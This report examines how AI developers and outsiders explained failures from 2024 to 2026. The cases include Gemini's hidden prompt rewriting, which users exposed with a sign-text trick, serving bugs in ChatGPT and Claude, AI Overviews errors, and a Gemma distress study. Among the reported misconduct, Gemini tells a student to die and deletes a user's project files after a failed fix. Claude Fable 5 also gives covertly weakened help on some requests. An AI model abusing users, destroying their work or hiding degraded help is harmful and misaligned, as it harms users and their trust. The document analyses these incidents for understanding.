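OpenAI did not publish how its adjustment worked, but users found a way to expose it. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". According to a report archived in the AI Incident Database, the picture showed a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a sign reading "FEMALE". The system had evidently added a word to the end of each prompt, and the image model drew that word on the sign. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* describes another generated picture, from October 2023, in which the words "ethnically ambiguous" appeared as lettering.

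Some people described the same trick working on Gemini, with a medieval English king whose sign read "black african", but that example is secondhand. A better one comes from a user who asked on February 21 for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley company. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user hadn't mentioned any. The most likely explanation is that something in the system had added those words and the language model treated them as the user's. Other captions also support this explanation, such as one that introduced "diverse soldiers from Oliver Cromwell's army".

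This is better evidence than a chatbot's answer to a question about its own workings. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that a user on X apparently got Gemini to describe the rewriting. Ars Technica found the description plausible, but Gemini could have made it up. The Fairchild user had not asked about hidden instructions, so the request gave Gemini no cue to invent them.

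The most detailed account is Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published on Pirate Wires, a site very hostile to Google's diversity policies. Unnamed people close to the project told Solana that Gemini sent image requests to a second, smaller language model used only to rewrite them. They said Google had trained that model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, on examples from a third model, which was given a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. In Solana's illustration, "show me an auto mechanic" becomes a list that includes an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench. Outsiders could not check any of this, but the account is specific and consistent with the captions.

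If Solana's sources are right, the cause was both training and configuration. Imagen 2 was sound, and the fault was in the system Google had built around it. But part of that system was a small model that had learned to add diversity, so deleting the preamble would no longer have helped. Google would have had to retrain the small model or bypass it.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, suggested to the Washington Post that Gemini might make ten pictures for each request, rank them by skin tone and show the four darkest. Ranking could explain why requests for a chef rarely produced a white one. It explains the soldiers less well, because it can only select from pictures the image model has already made, and a model given "German soldier, 1943" should seldom draw a Black soldier without further instructions. Ranking also doesn't explain the phrase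 "you mentioned". Google may have used both methods, but rewriting requests explains more of Gemini's behavior.

Users' prompts were therefore very probably rewritten before they reached Imagen 2, although Google's explanation did not mention this. It is much less certain whether the rewriting came from a written instruction or a specially trained model. Google could have tested directly whether rewriting caused the false pictures by sending the original prompts to Imagen 2 and counting how many false pictures remained. The programmer John Carmack wanted companies to publish such instructions and suspected that many were ashamed of theirs, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024).

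### A controlled test of diversity instructions

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how such additions affect historical accuracy. The researchers tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They could not include Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

The researchers built 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it, and records which races or genders were present and which was most common. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the events and filled in the answers from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93 percent of the answers correct.

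For each case, the researchers asked for a picture of representative members of the group, then repeated the request with one of two additions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups", or gender groups in the gender cases. The second was milder and only raised the possibility that people of any skin color or gender could belong to the group. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories and two genders.

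One of the study's measures is the share of the seven racial categories that a picture gets right, either by showing a group that was present or by leaving out one that was absent.

| Racial groups correctly shown or left out | Plain request | "Diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of skin color" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64.9% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 63.7% | 58.6% | 60.8% |

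Another measure compares the number of groups in the picture with the number in the historical record. DALL-E 3 showed about 1.3 too many racial groups for plain requests and 2.0 to 2.2 too many with the additions. The additions increased diversity in 55 percent of the race cases, and in nearly two thirds of the cases where diversity increased, the picture also became less accurate. The study's headline averages include gender results, which are less dependable. One row of the gender results is identical for the two systems, which looks like a copying error.

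Some of this effect is unsurprising, because asking for diverse racial groups in a scene that contained only one is a request for a false picture. But the milder addition contained no request for diversity, and it made DALL-E 3 just as inaccurate. A developer could therefore get a strong effect from an instruction that sounds harmless.

About a third of the categories were also wrong with the plain requests. ChatGPT may have contributed to DALL-E 3's errors, since it already rewrote requests to make the pictures more diverse. But Stable Diffusion 2.0, which the researchers ran themselves, did no better. Image models of that period were poor at depicting who took part in historical events even when nobody asked for diversity, so limited capability was part of the problem.

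To improve accuracy, Wan and colleagues then had a language model use relevant Wikipedia passages to add facts about who was present before DALL-E 3 generated each image. Accuracy with the diversity phrase rose to 69 percent, higher than for requests without the phrase. Telling the language model to think step by step without looking anything up brought accuracy back only to between 63 and 65 percent. In some cases its reasoning included the correct fact that only men had been present, followed by a plan to add women anyway.

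The study shows that a diversity instruction is enough to produce errors like Gemini's. The remedy also supports Raghavan's claim that the fault lay in missing exceptions, since a system that checked the history could improve while keeping the instruction. But the study cannot show whether Gemini used such an instruction or how strongly Google worded it. It also did not examine refusals, so it has no bearing on Raghavan's second explanation.

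### Explanations of the mechanism and of the motive

Google's leaders and its critics mostly agreed that the company had deliberately made Gemini's pictures more diverse. They disagreed about why it had done so and why nobody had stopped the result from reaching users.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told an audience in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through "not thorough testing" (Fortune, 2024). Insufficient testing explains why Google missed the fault but doesn't identify it. Mitchell, whose criticism in Time was similar but more specific, thought the team had foreseen that Gemini might show too many white people but had not worked through other foreseeable uses, such as pictures of historical groups that really were white. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, guessed in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*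 that the people responsible had lacked the time and resources to do the work properly.

Solana's sources cast some doubt on Brin's account. They said people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google had found the problem but failed to act on it. The first Reddit complaint also came almost two weeks before the pause.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI lab DeepMind, called variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). His explanation of what went wrong matches Raghavan's account of missing exceptions. The pictures alone can't confirm his claim that Google meant well.

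Critics inferred a different motive from the same pictures. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, posted a cartoon that labeled Gemini's path "Woke Racist". Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argued that Google must have engineered the behavior deliberately, since no unguided process would learn what Nazi uniforms looked like and also learn that the soldiers were African. This is a good argument that someone intervened, but it does not show that anyone intended African Nazis, because a general instruction to vary ethnicity would produce them even if nobody had thought of that case.

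The pictures of soldiers fit poorly with the idea of a political plan, because showing a racially mixed Nazi army hides the regime's racism, which a team devoted to racial justice would presumably not want. The refusals to draw white couples fit the critics' view better, because Gemini was treating one group differently. But Gemini did draw white people for the Washington Post's reporter, so Google had not banned them outright.

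Solana also described a company in which employees were afraid to object to diversity policies, and quoted one person who estimated that about half of the team's engineering hours went to diversity. Such a culture could explain why warnings had no effect. But Solana spoke mainly to discontented employees, and they could not name a person responsible. Stratechery, another critic, accused Google of timidity and pointed to its long-standing sensitivity to accusations of bias. Fear of bad publicity, political conviction and the wish to please customers worldwide would all have led Google to add the same instruction, so knowing the mechanism does not show which mattered most.

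The best supported of these explanations traces the inaccurate images to an older bias in image models, which makes training an indirect cause. Image models learned to draw stereotypes from their training pictures. Google probably corrected for this by rewriting users' requests, and the correction produced historically false images. Mitchell therefore wanted companies to choose better training data instead of patching the finished system. That would address the stereotypes at their source, but it is slower and far more expensive.

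### After the pause

Hassabis expected pictures of people to return within a couple of weeks, but they took months, as Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?* pointed out. The delay is still consistent with a configuration cause. Google could have deleted the bad instruction in minutes, but that would have brought back the stereotypes it was meant to prevent. Google needed a rule that distinguished requests for a dog walker from requests for a soldier in 1943, and Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

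Google and OpenAI have since replaced the image models involved, so the screenshots and the figures from Wan and colleagues do not describe current systems. Correcting one bias without creating another remained difficult. Artists who used Stable Diffusion 3, a later model, said in interviews that a request that removed one stereotype could introduce another.

Hidden instructions also remained hard to verify. In *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025), a blogger describes asking a new Gemini image model for its base prompt the day after its release. The model produced a long text in several segments, but the blogger could not tell whether it was the real prompt or made up.

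## Faults in how models are served: ChatGPT in 2024 and Claude in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish two days before Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. OpenAI soon traced the fault to the systems that serve the model. Anthropic later gave similar explanations for two long periods of complaints about Claude. Many users suspected instead that the company had weakened Claude on purpose.

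### ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024

On the evening of February 20, 2024, users posted screenshots of what Gizmodo called wild, nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI opened an investigation and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an update meant to improve the user experience had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next word.

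A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. To continue a text, the software runs it through the model's weights and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). OpenAI found that some kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so the model "chose slightly wrong numbers".

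Suppose a correct calculation gives "Paris" a probability of 97 percent after "The capital of France is", and a faulty one gives it 40 percent and spreads the rest over other nouns. With the faulty one, the software will often pick a wrong word that still fits the grammar. Each odd choice then makes the next one more likely, as in Bing's long conversations. The text can stay grammatical after it stops making sense, because far more words fit a sentence's grammar than its meaning.

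OpenAI's explanation was so short that it confused outsiders. On LessWrong, in *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, one person asked whether the model had picked the wrong tokens from its list. Another thought "kernels" meant something like the core of an operating system, and compared the effect to a higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The temperature comparison is probably close, because if the software had mixed up the token numbers themselves, the output would have been a jumble of unrelated fragments from the first word.

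OpenAI did not name the GPUs or estimate how many conversations the bug affected. Still, neither bad training nor a capability limit can easily explain a failure that appeared after an update, occurred only on some hardware and ended with a software fix.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison reprinted, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen". He may have been right about Claude 3, but identical weights don't guarantee identical answers, as ChatGPT's gibberish had shown two months earlier.

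Complaints about Claude rose again in August 2025, and this time Anthropic found three faults. The company described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | When it was active | Claude models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; main fix on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings corrupted the choice of words | August 25 to 28 (Opus), to September 2 (Sonnet) | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
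| A compiler bug lost likely words | From about August 26 to September 4 (Haiku), to September 12 (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No figure |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4, which would accept a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its machines sent many more there. A user's follow-up messages would probably go to the same wrong server, so some people had consistently poor conversations while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

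McAllister does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. In *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025), an outside reader presumes that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. Even then, the cause would be configuration, because Anthropic solved the problem by correcting the routing.

The second fault resembled ChatGPT's. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting, or a program an obvious syntax error. Anthropic had said in an earlier notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on August 30, that a rollout of new serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before the company reversed it. The dates match, so this was probably the same fault. If so, it affected Sonnet 4 for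 five days longer.

The third fault took the most work to explain. To pick Claude's next token, the software considers only the most likely candidates, which it finds by sorting probabilities held on many chips. Some of these calculations ran at a higher numerical precision than others, so they could give different answers for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes return completely wrong results.

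The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reduced it to a short piece of code, which Anthropic shared with Google's TPU compiler team. This is a good counterfactual test because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed it on September 9 among the models this bug had affected. By September 17, Anthropic's engineers had failed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and had reversed the change there only as a precaution.

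Anthropic's routine tests missed all three faults. McAllister says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final test score may hardly change. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that had gone wrong unless users had submitted them as feedback. Because each fault affected different platforms at different rates, the complaints looked random. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a change they had made to request routing that day.

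These explanations have better support than Microsoft's for Bing or Google's for Gemini. Anthropic could match each fault to a dated change. The two TPU faults did not affect customers who used the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, whereas a badly trained model would have failed there too. Anthropic also says the answers recovered when engineers corrected the software, without any retraining. Outsiders have to trust the company for most of this, including its claim that the weights stayed the same. But a customer of both Amazon's platform and Anthropic's could have checked part of it by sending the same questions to each in late August and comparing the answers.

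### Complaints about Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs programs for developers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that users found it ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes on long tasks. On April 23, Anthropic attributed the problems to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* stated that customers who connected their own programs directly to Claude through its API were unaffected.

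The first was a change to Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users could change the setting back, but most left it alone. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

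The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for each edit remain available. On March 26 Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The program was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude worked, it had less and less record of its reasons, and it repeated itself and chose tools oddly. The bug also prevented the servers from reusing stored calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

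Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, more than two weeks after introducing it. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so on April 16 the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. On one test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. As with Gemini's pictures, correcting a model's habit had caused a new problem.

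The 3 percent figure is the only effect size Anthropic published for any of the three changes. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The two figures measure different things, and the article does not describe Kennedy's method in enough detail to show how much of the difference between them is real.

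### Complaints that the three changes do not explain

The three changes came too late to explain some of the complaints. The best-known analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who studied logs of Claude Code sessions. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before editing to editing almost immediately. The March 26 bug and the April 16 prompt line came after this shift. The lower default could explain what happened from March 4 onward, but Laurenzo estimated that the length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by about 67 percent by late February.

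Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to her in early April that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users. He said the stored logs no longer contained it, so someone analyzing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This does not refute her estimate. According to VibeCodeHQ, she had inferred the length of the reasoning from a signature attached to each block, which tracked the true length closely in 7,146 cases where she could see both. The 67 percent drop also came before Anthropic began hiding the text.

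Cherny also mentioned a change on February 9, when Opus 4.6 began to decide how long to reason about each step. He thought this usually worked better than a fixed amount. A few hours later, after reading five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, he was less sure. The user's sessions had all run at high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problem. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but it had been correct in the turns with long reasoning. Cherny suggested switching the feature off while his team investigated. One user who did so reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results.

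Anthropic's report of April 23 does not list this feature among the causes. If Claude was wrong about when it needed to reason, the cause was at least partly its training, because Anthropic had left that decision to the model. Willison (2026) concluded from the report that "the models themselves were not to blame". The report supports that conclusion for the three changes it describes, but Cherny's transcripts suggest that it is not true of every complaint.

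### The suspicion of deliberate weakening

Many users suspected instead that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power, because demand had grown very quickly. They had some reason to think so, since the company had suffered outages, tightened its limits at peak hours, and announced fewer large data center deals than some of its competitors. OpenAI's revenue chief told staff in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though as a competitor OpenAI had an interest in saying so.

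Anthropic has consistently denied making its models worse on purpose. In September 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Users were less inclined to believe the second denial because the company's account had changed. According to Nolan, Anthropic first implied nothing was wrong, then defended some changes as improvements users had asked for, and admitted engineering mistakes only after weeks of complaints.

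The denial also depends on what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its tests that the results would be slightly worse. It did not change the weights, and it announced the lower default in a message inside Claude Code.

If the second change had worked as planned, all three would also have reduced the number of tokens Claude processed. Anthropic's stated reasons were shorter waits and lower costs for users. A shortage of computing power would have been another reason to make the same changes. The two explanations are compatible, because the bug explains what went wrong in the software and a shortage would explain why engineers might have been looking for savings.

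Outsiders could look for rationing by running the same programming tasks with the same settings every hour for several weeks. If Anthropic was saving capacity, the results should get worse when demand peaks, whereas a bug in resumed sessions should not produce a daily pattern. Laurenzo did find a daily pattern in her logs. From March on, the length of Claude's reasoning varied more by hour, and it was shortest at 5 and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when American internet use is high. She took this as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to load, and Cherny's reply did not address it. However, her logs came from ordinary work, and people may give Claude different tasks in the evening than in the morning. Since February the model had also been setting the length of its reasoning for each task, so a different mix of tasks could have produced the pattern.

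Anthropic's response to the complaints is some evidence against rationing. It restored high effort in April, while it was still short of capacity, and set an even higher default for Opus 4.7. That would have been hard to do if it had lowered the setting mainly because it was running out of chips. On the other hand, some users still found Claude Code barely usable after the last fix on April 20.

Anthropic could settle most of the question with its records of which model version, effort setting and numerical precision it used for each request. It published dates, mechanisms and one test result, but no hourly measurements of quality, and it did not let outsiders inspect the records. The engineering report therefore gives good reason to believe that the three changes did harm, but much less reason to rule out a shortage as another cause.

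### Later cases in 2026

Less than seven weeks after that report, Anthropic did release a model with a hidden limit. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, and readers of its 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, found that the model was designed to give weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 percent of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would get no notice of the weaker help, whereas the system openly switched to a less powerful model for risky questions about biology or computer security.

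Critics called this "secret sabotage", and within about a day Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner.

Anthropic did this to keep people from using Claude to speed up AI development, so the case isn't evidence that it rationed computing power in the spring. But it shows that a developer can deliberately weaken some answers without telling the people who receive them. The critics knew about it because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card.

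Users can learn much less from a status notice. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. The first notice listed three affected parts of the company's API but gave no cause.

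## Replies Google put down to model error, 2024 to 2026

Google has explained several embarrassing replies as mistakes or glitches of the AI itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic blamed the software that ran their models. Google's explanation is fairly convincing for its search engine's advice to put glue on pizza, because anyone could read the web pages behind the answer. It is much less convincing for its chatbot telling a student to die or calling itself a disgrace 86 times.

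### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and placed above the ordinary search results. Users soon found absurd ones. One suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* mentions a third, which said that only 17 American presidents had been white.

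Google published an explanation, *AI Overviews*, later that month. It said that the search engine finds pages that rank highly for the query, and the model should write only what those pages support. Google therefore argued that Overviews rarely make things up and that most errors have other causes. The model may misread the query or the wording of a page, or the web may have little good information on the subject.

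The answer about eating rocks had several of these causes. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discuss it. But a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject. The search engine found that page, and the model repeated the joke as health advice. The advice to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

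Outsiders could check this because Overviews link to web pages. Platformer's reporter also got the rock answer, in a version that recommended one to three a day, and traced it to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* traced the glue answer to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The suspect text was public, unlike the hidden instructions that users of Bing's chatbot and Gemini's image generator had to guess at.

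Mistaking a joke for advice is a capability limit if the model could not have recognized the joke. Google did not report whether the same model could recognize it when asked directly if the article was serious. The system's design also contributed, because a model that has to follow the top search results will repeat any nonsense in them, even if it learned in training that people do not eat rocks. Most of the fixes Google described were to this system. Google limited satire and forum posts as sources and stopped showing Overviews for some nonsensical queries. These changes reduced the number of jokes the model encountered but did not improve its ability to recognize them.

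Fortune (2024) reported on June 12 that the glue advice was still appearing after the first repairs, and 9to5Google found that Overviews had begun citing news articles about the error as support for putting glue on pizza. Those articles were plentiful and not satirical, so a lack of good sources cannot explain this. The system had failed to distinguish a report about bad advice from the advice itself, which supports Google's claim that the model misreads pages.

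Google's figures are less informative. It found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. But Google describes these violations as harmful or obscene content, so they probably don't include errors such as a wrong count of presidents. Google said only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page.

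### The reply that told a student to die

On November 13, 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for coursework on aging. Its reply to a quiz question called him a waste of time and resources, a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please."

CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Google explained the message as an example of how language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses." Google also said the message broke its policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones.

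"Nonsensical" implies a capability limit, but the word fits this reply only in that Gemini did not answer the question. Unlike the gibberish that ChatGPT produced in February 2024, the reply is grammatical, builds up through a series of parallel insults and addresses its reader directly as "human".

Reddy shared the whole conversation, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024). Gemini gave ordinary answers to his first 19 messages, including several true-or-false questions like those at the end, so it could do the task. When he asked which of four descriptions was psychological abuse, Gemini wrongly chose misusing an older person's money over harassment and threats. A lack of ability usually leads to this kind of mistake, a wrong answer given in the normal polite tone.

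His 20th message was messier than the others, with two quiz questions run together, several blank lines and the stray word "Listen". The model may have misinterpreted his request as a result. But a misinterpreted request would normally lead to an irrelevant answer or a request for clarification, so this explains the missing answer better than it explains the insults.

Some readers suspected that Reddy had secretly provoked the reply. In *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, Al-Sibai reports theories that he had set up a custom Gemini persona or hidden a message in the chat. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one person thought "Listen" might come from a hidden audio instruction. Others answered that it was probably the label of an audio button, which Reddy had copied from the quiz page along with the text. Reddy denied doing anything to cause the reply. Google, which presumably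 had the full record, did not blame him, but it also did not answer when CBS News asked whether users could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

Others attributed the reply to the subject of the conversation. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that Gemini's reply was based on the negative theme of the chat. A Hacker News commenter suggested that, after so many questions about abuse, Gemini had got stuck producing examples of it. An abuser might tell an older person "You are not needed" or call them "a burden on society", but "Human" and "a stain on the universe" sound more like a hostile machine in science fiction. On either theory, the model had learned to write such text in pretraining, and post-training had not made it unlikely enough.

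Chance probably mattered too. When hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, some will see one-in-a-million replies. A model can occasionally produce an unlikely opening such as "This is for you, human", and the rest of the reply follows fairly naturally from it. But the weights determine which continuations are possible, so a full explanation still has to include a cause in training.

Two days later, other people were continuing the shared conversation. When one wrote "But I don't want to", Gemini produced more hostile drafts, including one arguing that the user's death would be best for everyone (PPC Land, 2024). This is weak evidence about the original cause, because a model with a hostile reply in its input tends to produce more of them. Another user found that the harmful replies came "pretty often" when a message ended with an extra space, and stopped after a short wait or on a different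 account. If that is right, the original reply was not a one-off, and something outside the weights, such as a filter, affected what users saw.

In its statement, Google did not explain why its filters had failed. The company says Gemini has safety filters against disrespectful and violent replies, and "Please die" should be easy to catch. So a configuration failure probably let the insult through, whatever made the model write it. The transcript does not show how a filter rated the reply or which instructions Gemini was running under. Google called the incident isolated and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation, which would protect users but also end the outsiders' experiments.

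### "I am a disgrace"

In the summer of 2025, Gemini's insults were directed at itself. Cook (2025), in *Self-loathing AI*, reprints a reply in which Gemini failed to fix a program, called the code cursed, wrote "I am a fool" and said it would delete the entire project. It then deleted the files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025). In a longer reply that spread in August, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer (2025) reported.

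On August 7 Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. A spokesperson said that less than 1 percent of Gemini's traffic was affected and that Google had already released some updates, according to Windows Central (2025).

Kilpatrick did not say whether the bug was in the model or in the software around it. Language models do fall into loops, as Bing's chatbot did with Roose. A loop can explain why Gemini wrote the sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence insulted Gemini. The June reply contains no loop and moves coherently from the failed program to an apology and a decision to delete the files.

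TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) mentions a rival theory from The Register, that Gemini had learned to imitate gloomy robots in fiction. Like the similar theory about Bing, it does not explain why other chatbots behaved differently.

### How researchers provoked and measured distress

Researchers could study Google's Gemma models more closely because anyone can download their weights. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task and then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong.

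Many of the tasks were impossible. One was to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way, and the prompt falsely stated that a solution existed. Others were simple questions, such as the capital of France, or requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. The rejections ranged from "No, that's not right" to sarcasm and abuse, and the conversations lasted three to eight turns.

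Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 replies from each model from 0 to 10, based on the most distressed passage in each reply. "I am confused" would score 1 or 2, and "I am going insane" 5 or 6. Scores of 5 and above counted as high frustration. Claude made some mistakes, such as giving a 5 to a reply about app design that contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". But when GPT-5-mini rescored 260 replies, 78 percent of its scores were within a point of Claude's. The differences between models were also far too large for such errors to explain.

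Gemma 3 27B, the larger of two Gemma models in the study, showed high frustration in 35 percent of its replies on average, and in more than 70 percent of the eight-turn conversations. Some of its replies degenerated into capital letters and rows of crying emoji. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had raised frustration scores and criticized itself, but neither it nor Gemini 2.5 Pro became incoherent. The rate was below 1 percent for the non-Google models (Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo).

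Being stuck on a problem was not enough to cause the distress. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Okay", Gemma's frustration scores stayed low, even on the impossible puzzles. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, the share of its puzzle replies showing high frustration by the fifth turn fell from about 80 percent to about 14 percent.

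Kilpatrick may therefore have been partly right about a loop, because Gemma's earlier replies made its later ones worse, much as Branwen had suggested for Bing. But 14 percent is still far above the rate for the other companies' models, so Gemma was prone to distress even without this feedback.

### Comparing Gemma before and after post-training

To find out where the tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base models, which have had only pretraining. A base model does not reliably act as a chatbot, so the researchers could not test it by rejecting its answers for eight turns. They took 20 of Gemma's distressed replies, cut them short, and had Claude rephrase what was left to remove Gemma's style. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued the text. For the ten puzzle replies, one cut kept only the first 20 tokens, to test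 whether a model would introduce distress from a neutral start.

Gemma's base model expressed high frustration in 2 percent of its continuations from these neutral openings, and the post-trained Gemma did so in 6 percent. The post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Across the whole experiment, the three base models behaved broadly alike, but post-training made Gemma more likely to express distress and made Qwen and OLMo less likely to.

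This comparison can separate a training cause from a capability limit because the two versions of Gemma share the same pretraining. If Gemma wrote despairing replies because the puzzles were too hard for it, its base model should have written them at least as often, since post-training is unlikely to have made Gemma worse at arithmetic. Qwen and OLMo should have written them too, because no model can solve an impossible puzzle. The two Gemmas differ in post-training, which most likely accounts for the post-trained version's higher rate. The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because it used only ten puzzle replies, all originally Gemma's.

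The researchers also tried to correct the behavior with a small training run using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to favor the better of two replies to the same prompt. To get calm replies from Gemma, they added reassurance to the prompts, such as saying that finding a solution and proving there is none both "are wins". Even then, 10.5 percent of the replies showed high frustration, so the researchers kept only the calm ones. They then removed the reassurance from the prompts and paired 280 calm replies with frustrated ones.

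After one training pass through these pairs, Gemma's rate of high frustration fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. The training data contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to other questions, and Gemma's scores on mathematics and science tests did not drop. By the standard of OpenAI's Codex paper, Gemma was already capable of responding without high frustration before this training.

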